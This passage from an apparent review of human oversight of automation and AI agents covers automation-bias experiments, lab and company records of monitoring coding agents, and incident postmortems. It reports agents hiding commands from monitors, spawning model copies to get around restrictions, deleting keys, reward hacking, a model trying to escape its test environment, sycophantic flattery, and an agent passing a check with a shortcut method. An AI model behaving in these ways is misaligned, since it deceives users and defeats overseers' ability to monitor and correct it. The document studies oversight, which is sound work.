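The benefit in normal running is the best supported of these results. Performance after a breakdown fell with automation in five of the nine experiments, and barely changed or improved slightly in the other four. Situation awareness fell in five experiments, stayed level in four and rose in two. The workload result is the weakest, because it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (t = −1.28 across 12 experiments).

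The loss seems to become steep when automation moves from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of that boundary, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with normal performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. The researchers attribute this to people understanding the situation better when they choose actions themselves, which helps them when the automation stops.

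The −0.90 figure warrants more caution than it usually gets. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a complete breakdown. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. The boundary is plausible and has a little evidence behind it, but it is not a well-measured threshold.

An AI developer could still use it as a working assumption. A monitor that flags a conversation is analysing information. If the monitor also recommends suspending the account, and a reviewer only has to click "approve", the software is choosing the action. A developer worried about how reviewers would cope without the monitor should have them choose the response themselves, at least some of the time, and accept that reviews will be slower. The researchers found no intermediate degree of automation that gave the benefits without any of the drawbacks.

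Rankings cannot show whether the tradeoff is worthwhile, because they omit the size of the effects. An aid that saved an hour every day but added ten minutes to a yearly breakdown would produce the same rankings as one that saved ten minutes a day but caused a disaster once a year. A company would have to estimate how often its automation fails and how much harm each failure does.

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments, and none trained people by letting them experience failures beforehand. Earlier work suggests that such training changes how people use automation, so a company that rehearses failures might lose less than these averages imply.

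### Nuclear crews in realistic simulators

Studies of professional operators better test whether the lumberjack effect matters outside the laboratory. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) report on licensed nuclear crews who carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator. The experiment compared a manual condition with three increasing degrees of automation in a computer system that helped crews through the procedures. Situation awareness rose with automation. They found no effect on workload or on how the crews performed when something failed, and they warned designers against extending results from simple tasks to complex work.

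Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, had already presented figures for what appears to be the same experiment, which dates from 2002. The rise in situation awareness only just reached statistical significance, at p = 0.05. But the operators rated their out-of-the-loop difficulty higher as automation increased, and this result was statistically stronger.

Wickens and colleagues object that the experiment never tested the lumberjack effect, because the fault was in a plant valve that would not close, while the aid kept working. A crew with a working aid might well handle a faulty valve better than a crew without one, but we would learn nothing from that about what happens when the aid stops working or gives wrong advice. They also point out that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show both sides of the trade-off.

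They also doubt the measure of situation awareness. It tested whether operators knew which plant readings were important at a given moment, not whether they knew the readings themselves. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Finally, they argue that Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the operators' own ratings, and that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference.

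In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five criticisms and kept their sceptical conclusion. Their 2018 presentation had anticipated two of the criticisms. The situation awareness measure had picked up differences between scenarios and had worked well in another experiment at the same laboratory. Similar methods had produced expected effects in other experiments there, which makes it less likely that this experiment was too insensitive. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) takes up the question of the valve more generally. It argues that researchers have never settled which failures are suitable for testing these predictions, and uses three aviation safety events to challenge a narrow definition of automation failure.

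For an AI developer, the valve corresponds to the model and the aid to the automated monitor. If a model starts misbehaving while the monitor works properly, the nuclear result is more relevant, and it gives no reason to think that staff with automated support will respond worse. If the monitor no longer recognises some kind of harm, the experiments with failing aids are closer. Both can happen at once, since a monitor is most likely to miss a new kind of misbehaviour, and neither side's experiments cover that case well.

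#### Expertise, task and displays

Unlike the students, the nuclear crews were experts, worked as a team, and used a simulator that reproduced the many displays of a real plant. A student may have learned the task that morning and have little else to rely on when the aid fails. The meta-analysis found no sign that expertise or better displays changed the trade-off, but only three of its experiments used experts, and the researchers thought their test of displays was too weak to rule out an effect.

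Jamieson and Skraaning go further and argue that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind. They hold that a complex system's behaviour emerges from so many interactions that experiments on a simple task cannot reliably predict how people will perform in it. They would rather observe complex work and draw design principles from that. Their argument is a reasonable objection to basing a company's plans on a number from a student experiment. It applies equally to a developer who wants reassurance from the nuclear crews' results, because an AI company is not much like a power plant either.

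The 2018 presentation covers three other simulator experiments. In one, run in France in 2002, automated procedures made routine work more efficient with no detectable effect on situation awareness, workload or performance in a failure. The result favors automation, but the participants were mostly engineers who worked alone, and they didn't have to use the automated procedures. The test statistics suggest there were only about six participants.

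In another experiment, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators helped when something failed. None of the operators was used to automation that ran the whole plant. Jamieson and Skraaning expected to find many out-of-the-loop problems, so they searched the performance data, the videos and interviews with the crews. They classed 17 cases as probably out of the loop and 127 as in the loop. After specialists had examined the 17, they concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

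The third experiment, from 1998, shows that the degree of automation can be hard to measure. Experts had sorted six realistic scenarios into more and less automated ones. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the sorting by counting how many automatic devices were active, for how long, and how much the operators did by hand. They could get almost any classification, depending on the formula they used. An AI company would have the same problem. It may run hundreds of small tools, some that only sort messages and others that suspend accounts, and there is no obvious way to combine these into one degree of automation.

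Jamieson and Skraaning also collected six experiments with realistic settings, including work by pilots and air traffic controllers. No result in their table shows situation awareness or recovery getting worse with automation. However, several of the six did not measure recovery, and the researchers who conducted the meta-analysis cite the pilot experiment as evidence for the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues complain that Jamieson and Skraaning attach caveats to the studies that support the lumberjack effect but not to those that contradict it.

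*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on partly automated cars as mixed. For example, some experiments found a clear increase in glances away from the road, and others did not.

The lumberjack effect seems real in some tasks, but nobody knows how large it is among professionals. The nuclear experiment weakens the claim that more automation always reduces situation awareness. It does not show that experts are safe when their aid fails, because the aid kept working.

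### Accepting the machine's answer

People can also accept the automation's mistakes while it is running, which is called automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, a judgement like the one Patriot missile crews got wrong in 2003. They gave an answer, received a suggestion, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn varied whether the suggestion came from an AI system or a human analyst, and how competent they said the source was.

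People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the machine's advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to over-trust it, and the bias levelled off among those with the most knowledge. People's answers also depended on the difficulty of the task, their general trust in AI, and how competent the experimenters had said the source was.

This may offer only limited reassurance about AI developers, whose staff know a great deal about AI, because the participants were members of the public making a few judgements with nothing at stake. Staff who understand how language models work may also not know how often their own monitor misses a particular kind of fraud. The finding about stated competence may matter more, because a company's staff hear about their monitor's accuracy from the colleagues who built it.

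People who distrust an AI system may still not have time to check it. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which people with training in psychology or computer science checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many of them tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about other approaches, such as working out where the AI tended to go wrong or concentrating on borderline grades.

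Those approaches resemble what a safety team does when it reads the most suspicious flags first. The workshops had no comparison group, so they cannot show which approach catches the most errors. Faas and colleagues also consider whether people want to do the work, which the experiments on attention mostly leave out. Someone who used to grade tests and now only inspects a machine's grades may stop trying to correct them, even with the knowledge and authority to do so.

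### Developers and AI-written code

Software developers are a closer match for the staff of an AI company. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment with 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who had to learn an unfamiliar Python library. Half could use an AI assistant and half wrote the code by hand. All then took a quiz on what they had just used. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished slightly sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

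How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Engineers who handed the coding over to it scored below 40% on average, while those who asked it for explanations or asked conceptual questions did about as well as people without AI. Shen and Tamkin did not assign these habits at random, so perhaps the more curious engineers would have learned more with any tool. Still, the result fits Endsley and Kiris's view that the harm comes from passively receiving an answer.

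The experiment is good evidence about people learning something new in a single session, but weaker evidence about an experienced engineer reviewing code in a language they have used for ten years. The assistant answered questions in a chat rather than completing whole jobs by itself. An agent that writes a complete program leaves its user with less to do, so the loss of understanding could be larger, but that is an extrapolation.

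First-hand use can also mislead people. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, published a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks, with AI allowed or forbidden at random for each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown itself is out of date because the tools were from early 2025. But the developers misjudged the effect of AI even though they used it directly, on code they knew well, and it took measurement to reveal their mistake. Critics who want staff to rely more on direct information need to allow for such errors.

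Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument about lost skills to AI agents. They describe research in which experienced developers took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also describe approval fatigue, in which people who face a long series of permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Their remedies include deliberate pauses in the agent's work, rotating reviewers, and training people to recognise when they are tired. This is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and some of its evidence comes from developers' own accounts, so it is better evidence that these habits exist than of how much harm they do.

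These shortcuts are sometimes reasonable. If a test covers the behavior that matters, trusting it is better than reading 2,000 lines of code badly. But this is riskier when the agent wrote both the code and the test, because one misunderstanding can then produce a bug and a test that accepts it.

#### People, automated reviewers and both together

The critics' case would be much stronger if people caught more ordinary errors than software does. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI found that an AI model trained to write critiques of code caught more bugs than human contractors whom the company paid to review code. When the errors occurred naturally rather than being inserted for the experiment, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to the human ones in 63% of cases.

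The model also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone but reported fewer nonexistent ones, so their main contribution was to remove false positives.

OpenAI ran this comparison on its own product, and the contractors were reviewing unfamiliar code, which probably put them at a disadvantage compared with engineers who maintain a system. The models are also old, and newer ones may be better reviewers. But newer models also write the code, and their remaining mistakes may be harder for anyone to see. The experiment supports using automated reviewers for common errors. It does not show how well a team of a human and an automated reviewer would handle an error that the automated reviewer cannot recognise, where the human might contribute much more.

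### From individuals to organisations

Most of these experiments measured individuals or small crews over a few hours, whereas the question about developers concerns organisations over months. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which leads to retraining or redesign. The laboratory work is almost entirely about real-time oversight. A developer's safety team does some real-time oversight when it reviews flags, but most of its important decisions are systemic.

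The results on attention probably transfer best to AI companies. A reviewer there has the same difficulty as anyone else in watching for rare events while doing another job, and working longer hours is unlikely to fix this. The results on recovery transfer less well, because a student whose navigation program fails has to choose a route at once, whereas a safety team can often call in colleagues, read old records or switch off a feature while it investigates.

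Skill loss is harder to judge, because a single session is too short for a skill to decay. The engineers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment failed to learn the library, rather than forgetting what they already knew about it. An afternoon's experiment cannot show whether this gap in their knowledge would matter years later, when the tools may also have improved.

Organisations can correct individual errors, for instance by having two people read the same conversation. If each reader independently misses 20% of harmful conversations, together they miss only 4%. But if both instead read the same machine-written summary, and it leaves out the harmful part in 20% of cases, they still miss 20%. Adding people helps only to the extent that they have separate ways of finding out what happened.

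Organisations can also perpetuate individual oversight errors by training models on them, a feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues warn about. If tired users approve bad work and the developer treats their approvals as a sign of quality, the next model learns to produce more bad work. An experiment on a single operator could not detect this harm, because it appears in a later version of the system and affects people who never saw the original approval.

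A company could test much of this on its own safety teams. It could randomly assign half of them to spend an hour a week reading raw conversations, and the other half to spend the hour reading machine summaries of the same conversations. After six months, it could plant an identical fault that the monitor does not detect in each team's area, then measure how long each team took to notice it and how much of the service they switched off in response.

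## Operating records and fieldwork inside organisations

AI companies have published figures on how monitoring works among their own staff and customers. These records cover millions of real tasks over months, a scale no experiment on students can match. But each company decides what to count, does the counting and chooses what to release, usually while it has a product or reputation to defend. Fieldworkers and survey researchers have less at stake in the results but observe far less of the activity.

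### OpenAI's internal coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its employees use. It said the system covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most powerful models at the time. It read everything an agent had seen and done, including the commands the agent ran and its chain of thought (the intermediate text a model writes before it answers). The more serious cases went to people for review within 30 minutes.

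The monitor raised roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in its first five months, or about seven a day, and IT Brief UK reported that they went to OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams. At that rate, OpenAI did not face the shortage of reviewers in the earlier calculation of review capacity. Without a monitor, people reading at random among the tens of millions of runs would have had to open at least 10,000, on average, to find one of these cases.

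Some agents had disguised commands by encoding them, which hid the commands from monitors. Others had called further copies of the model to get round a restriction, or tried to upload files to the public internet. In one run, an agent received the question "What is the time" hundreds of times and began issuing its own instructions, including one to delete the other party's login keys. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion, while some outsiders who read the transcript thought the agent was trying to make the questions stop. A severity score can't settle that disagreement, so people have to read the run itself, which the monitor made possible in this case.

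Less than 0.1% of traffic was unmonitored, and it came mainly from custom or local setups. Out of 20 million runs, 0.1% would still be 20,000. These runs are not a random sample, since employees who build their own setups may be doing the most unusual work.

Thirty minutes is also a long time for a coding agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted around 45 seconds from when the agent started working to when it stopped. In early January, only about one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. If OpenAI's agents worked at a similar pace, nearly all of them would have stopped before a reviewer opened the case. Detecting a problem within an hour is fast by most organisations' standards, but it lets staff repair damage more often than prevent it.

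A monitor built on the same model as the agents may also share their blind spots, or fail to report a copy of itself. OpenAI staff say that several monitors, including older models, read each run. This helps to the extent that the monitors make different mistakes.

### What the employees and the monitor both missed

OpenAI says the monitor flagged everything employees had reported, but employees mostly report what they can easily see. A deleted folder is obvious to its owner, and probably to a monitor too. The monitor therefore probably catches a larger share of reported incidents than of all incidents.

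An Anthropic test gives some idea of the size of this bias. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent in an artificial project. Claude Code asks for permission before it runs certain commands, and once in each session the experimenters replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous one. The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands. Auto mode, an automated monitor that approves or blocks commands in place of the user, blocked 937.

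Auto mode caught 137 of the 143 commands that testers refused, or 96%. Someone who knew only about those refusals, as OpenAI knew only about its employees' reports, would have taken 96% as auto mode's recall. Its true recall in the test was 89%, and 110 dangerous commands got past both the person and the software. The gap between the two rates is fairly small here because all the planted commands were meant to be obviously dangerous. It could be much larger for subtle harms that neither employees nor monitors are looking for.

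The strength of OpenAI's claim also depends on how many incidents employees reported. If they reported ten and the monitor flagged all ten, it could still be missing up to about a quarter of similar incidents, at the usual 95% confidence level. If they reported 300 and it flagged them all, that limit would fall to 1%. But no number of reports would reveal a kind of misbehaviour that employees cannot notice.

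Reading unflagged runs at random would be of limited help, because serious misbehaviour seems to be rare. If staff read 3,000 such runs and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one run in 1,000 was harmful. But 20 million runs could still include 20,000 harmful ones, 20 times the number of alerts. A company can better measure what share of rare events its monitor catches by planting some. OpenAI's staff did some of this when they deliberately provoked the agents. The share of those attempts that the monitor missed would be a better measure of the company's control than the number of alerts.

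### Anthropic's training environments

Anthropic had the opposite problem, with more flags than its staff could handle. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) covers the checking of training environments, so it concerns how the company makes a model rather than how it runs one. An environment is a simulated task on which a model practises, with a program that scores the result. If the scoring is flawed, the model can learn to get high scores by cheating, which is called reward hacking.

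Anthropic says it did not detect this habit in Claude Sonnet 3.7 until late in training. It then expanded its checks with each generation of models, from a handful of classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) to an automated review of every environment before and during training. By spring 2026, staff were producing new environments faster than the system could vet them. Each flagged environment also had to wait for a person to check the flag, and flaws accumulated faster than people could filter or fix them.

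In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. The people responsible for the environments tested and repaired them, while other teams rebuilt the underlying software and the review process. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings. It returned them to use only after someone had fixed them.

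The clearest failure was in the human step. Flags waited for a decision, and Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. The automated step also fell short, because it could not vet environments as fast as staff made them and some flaws went undetected. The 10% figure does not separate the two failures, since it could include both old flags that nobody had dealt with and flaws that only the new review found.

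A better detector alone could have made the backlog worse. If 12 flags arrive each day and staff can settle 10, the backlog after 100 days is 200 flags, and it grows faster if the software starts catching flaws it used to miss. The reviewers' mistakes may also have been reasonable guesses, if most of the flags they saw were false. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to make its flags more accurate. The stricter criteria will probably slow each review, so controlling the backlog will depend largely on the flags becoming more accurate.

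A simpler remedy was to make environments more slowly, and managers eventually stopped making them for a month. The freeze fits the description of blunt control, since it delayed sound changes along with flawed ones. But it was only partly due to a lack of information, because Anthropic already knew about many of the flaws and could not fix them quickly enough.

Anthropic made a narrower intervention in February. It had noticed a model in training writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one, and it went back to a version from before the behaviour appeared. It lost three days of training as a result.

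Anthropic also tested the effect of leaving flawed environments in use by training a model on 80 real environments that its reviews had found open to cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment, attack other systems and tamper with its own scoring. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment shows that flags of this kind matter, but not how much harm came from dismissing some of them, because training on 80 flawed environments together is likely to have a much stronger effect than training on a few that slip past a reviewer. Anthropic suspects that its checks prevented worse behaviour and that the flaws they missed may have contributed to that summer's evaluation incidents, but it has no comparison that would confirm either suspicion.

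### How customers supervise agents

Anthropic's records on Claude Code, the main large-scale data on what operators do, also show how customers supervise an agent. Users approved 97% of permission requests, according to the auto mode announcement. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%.

Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading, but the rate alone is not enough to establish this. If a careful user ought to refuse one request in 100, someone who refuses three may have caught every bad request or none of them. Stronger evidence is that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do object when asked about something they care about. But this difference could exist even if people read every request, because they can dislike a plan for many reasons, whereas most single commands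 are routine.

The planted commands are better evidence of fatigue. Testers refused about 17% of them early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's performance stayed level. Still, the testers were working on someone else's code in an exercise where they had nothing to lose. An engineer would probably check a command more carefully if it could delete their own company's database. Anthropic also chose the test and published the results to justify making auto mode the default.

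Anthropic also reports a difference between the modes in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But Anthropic did not assign users to one mode or the other, and a model graded the harm. The percentages also leave out unflagged sessions, so flagging harmless sessions more often in auto mode would be enough to make it look safer.

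Without automated monitoring, people often don't review an AI system's actions carefully by hand. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. About half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. For these people, an automated monitor adds a check where there was little or none.

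Anthropic concedes that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who reads every request properly. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, although it blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so, like the reports at OpenAI, they are biased towards noticeable problems.

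In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up proposed changes as permission to overwrite the project's history. Auto mode sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not persuade the monitor to approve an action. When engineers put the explanations and the results of the agent's commands back in, auto mode did worse on their test of overeager actions. OpenAI's monitor reads all of this material, including the chain of thought, which may reveal a plan before any action does.

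#### Automatic approval and interruptions

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they require manual approval less often but interrupt it more. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns they interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%.

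Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. Beginners check each action in advance, so they rarely need to stop the agent halfway, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible and counts against the idea that people who switch off approvals also stop paying attention.

The rise in interruptions has other possible causes. A longer turn gives the user more time to interrupt, and people who reach 750 sessions may have been different from the start. Many interruptions also have little to do with preventing harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Finding out whether experienced users have more control would require data on how often they stopped a harmful action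 in time.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The better results suggest that staff intervened less because there was less to correct, rather than because they had become less attentive.

Agents can also stop by themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This reduces the need for constant watching only if the agent recognises when it is unsure, since it would not stop to ask about a mistake it was confident in.

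These usage records also show how little a developer may see of its customers' agents. Claude classified the sessions, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand. For customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, the company could analyse only single actions, because it could not reliably link them into sessions. It could not tell whether a financial trade was real or simulated. Anthropic estimates that 73% of these actions involved a person in some way and that 0.8% were irreversible, but it might not see a customer's own review process.

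Automated classification gives Anthropic a rough picture of its product where it would otherwise have almost none. Critics might object that the developer then knows its product only through software, but hiring more human readers would not solve this, because the obstacles are privacy and the customer's ownership of the surrounding system.

### Inside a biology laboratory

Fieldwork covers far fewer cases but can show what a score leaves out. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report by Passi and Singh, describes their observations of a computational biology laboratory that tests how well AI agents do ordinary research tasks. Passi also helped make the earlier argument that agents push people out of the loop.

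One task used video of fruit flies to compare their speeds with a small light on and off. The agent was supposed to average each fly's speeds, then average those results across the group. Instead, it picked one fly and treated it as representative of the others. By chance, that fly moved at close to average speed, so the answer fell within the laboratory's tolerance and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. Their lead scientist called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

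This supports the critics' main point about direct information, because the score was fine and only someone who looked at the work could see the fault. It also shows how staff can turn such a discovery into a better automated test. The laboratory could, for instance, add videos in which one fly moves much faster than the rest, so that the same shortcut gives a wrong answer, although people would still have to find the next shortcut.

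A second case involves a quick check of an agent's work. The agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as planted or swinging. The lead scientist first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls, and if they don't, something has gone wrong. The check takes seconds and doesn't require reading logs, but the person doing it must know how flies walk.

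The plot can also mislead the expert checking it. Python starts numbering at zero and MATLAB at one, so an agent that moves data between these programming languages can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the plot looks right, so a simple program that compared frame numbers would be more likely than the expert to catch the error.

A company can keep complete logs and still have staff who know very little about what its agents did, because the logs can take so long to read. Passi and Singh cite a study of a system in which five agents worked together on a geography question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, containing 7,230 words, to produce the names of two cities. Reading the messages would take nearly half an hour at 250 words a minute.

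Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they already have information about the system and a means of changing it. In the systems they studied, builders had put most of their effort into ways to intervene, partly because adding a confirmation request is easier than explaining clearly what an agent has done. This emphasis may help explain why people approve so many requests.

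The laboratory's job is to test agents, so its researchers probably search much harder for hidden shortcuts than an ordinary user would. They also mostly examine runs after the agent has finished. Passi and Singh show that an agent can get a correct score by a bad method, and how people find out, but not how often it happens. They did not follow an AI developer's safety team, whose members have to choose which of thousands of runs to examine closely.

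### Interviews and surveys

Organisations differ widely in how they combine automation with human checks. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, all of whom were adopting generative AI to develop software or building it into their systems. The interviewees included an architect who worked on defence surveillance, a consultant on underwater vehicles for the energy sector and a design owner at a renewable energy provider.

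In two cases, engineers set out what the automation had to do before relying on it. The underwater consultant described a customer who wanted a vehicle to operate at the press of one button, a goal that engineers would have to break down into 250 testable parts. An architect of driver-assistance systems was aiming for a failure rate of one in 100 million per hour. At a national government ministry, however, 94% of staff used generative AI every day while officials were still writing the relevant policies.

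Bosch and colleagues conclude that whether giving AI more authority is good or bad depends on the organisation. They propose that problems arise when the AI's authority exceeds what the organisation's checks, containment, records and staff can support, and that too little authority creates needless friction. This fits Anthropic's experience, where production of training environments outgrew review of them. But the proposal is still a hypothesis, which they present for others to test. They chose the participants for variety, and one person from defence surveillance cannot represent military practice. Senior staff may also describe procedures more favourably than the people who carry them out.

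In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 programmers who used coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. An agent's actions can do damage that never appears in the code, such as exposing a password while reading a file. So a company that inspects only the finished code could miss the harm, even with careful reviewers.

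The 61% may sound worse than it is, because "at least one type" would include a programmer who approves requests to read files without close review but studies every command that deletes something, which is sensible. Programmers who knew about security or privacy incidents, or concerning practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. Knowing about the risk does not seem to make programmers careful, but it need not make them careless. Perhaps people who use agents heavily both see more incidents and approve more requests.

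The survey measured autonomy on a five-point scale, from close human supervision to independent work by the agent. An earlier version described five roles for the user, but people in the pilot found these hard to interpret. Answers differed much more between programmers than between kinds of work. This could be because supervision depends on personal habit, or because some programmers rated as "close supervision" what others placed in the middle of the scale. The researchers wrote their own questions and did not use a validated psychological scale.

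The sample also has problems. Wu and colleagues recruited people through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and through a paid research platform, and did not try to represent all programmers. They received 583 submissions and rejected 251 for finishing too quickly. One of the other rejected submissions included an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". Some AI-written answers may have survived the screening, which would matter especially in a survey about how people supervise AI.

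Two smaller studies look at how programmers supervise agents. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes a tool for supervising coding agents, includes a survey of 21 experienced users. Thirteen were concerned about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code. Even so, a slight majority of 11 preferred the agent to check in only at important milestones. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that programmers supervise an agent from the time they configure it and plan its work through to checking the results. They use informal practices that change as they go, so a count of approvals captures only a small part of their supervision.

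Most programmers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said that agents reduced their workload, though many found supervising them mentally demanding. When asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, they asked for reliability, but more than half of the answers also called for firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects. The survey covered individuals, so its results don't show how much control their employers have. A programmer who approves a command without reading it may work for a company whose monitor also checks that command, or for one that has no other check.

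## Incidents at commercial AI developers

Companies sometimes publish an account of what went wrong after a fault has got past all their checks. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published long accounts of this kind for a released product and for a set of internal tests. Unlike the experiments, which could not do so, these accounts cover whole organisations over weeks or months. They also give enough dates to work out who knew what and when.

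Companies' accounts of their own incidents can show whether a company trusted its automation too much, had none where it needed it, or had the information and failed to pass it on. They cannot show how often automation fails, because companies choose which failures to disclose, and those that harm outsiders or annoy many customers are the hardest to keep quiet. The accounts also leave out the faults that the same checks caught in time, so a developer whose monitors stop 99 faults out of 100 could publish the same report as one whose monitors stop half of them.

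### An update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update went through before release.

Software scored the model on prepared prompts about mathematics, coding and chat. Safety evaluations tested mostly for direct harm that a malicious user might cause. Experienced staff talked to the model at length, in what they called "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users.

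The model's evaluation scores generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some staff testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the users' positive response. It later called this the wrong decision.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. That is fair, but the testers had not identified sycophancy as the problem. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI also does not say how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine. If this was common, ignoring them this time was a more reasonable mistake than it looks in hindsight.

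The A/B test also recorded the reactions of real people rather than a machine's judgement. But people may give a flattering reply a thumbs-up because they enjoyed it, even if it didn't help them, so the total doesn't measure how many were helped. A larger test would have produced the same misleading result with greater statistical confidence.

OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. It believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial when tested alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The company was therefore training the model partly on user approval and then using the same approval to judge whether the training had worked. This is a version of the loop in which a company relies on signals from an environment it has helped to create.

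OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Staff monitored early usage and user feedback over the following two days, and by Sunday, about three days after the rollout began, they could see that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

Too much trust in automated measures is the best explanation for this case, though a missing measure also contributed. OpenAI's researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process had no test for sycophancy. A suitable test might have stopped the update before it reached anyone outside the company. OpenAI promised to add one, and to let qualitative concerns block a launch even when the metrics look good. Keeping the second promise will sometimes delay a good update because a tester felt uneasy about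 it.

### Bad answers from Claude

The quality of Claude's answers declined in August and September 2025, and customers noticed before Anthropic's evaluations detected the problem. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three bugs in the systems that run the model, rather than to a change in the model itself.

On August 5, some requests to one of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 4, started going to the wrong type of server. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Two more bugs had appeared on August 25 and 26. One of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

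Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not easily distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Engineers fixed the routing bug on September 4, 30 days after it appeared, but the fix took another two weeks to reach every platform.

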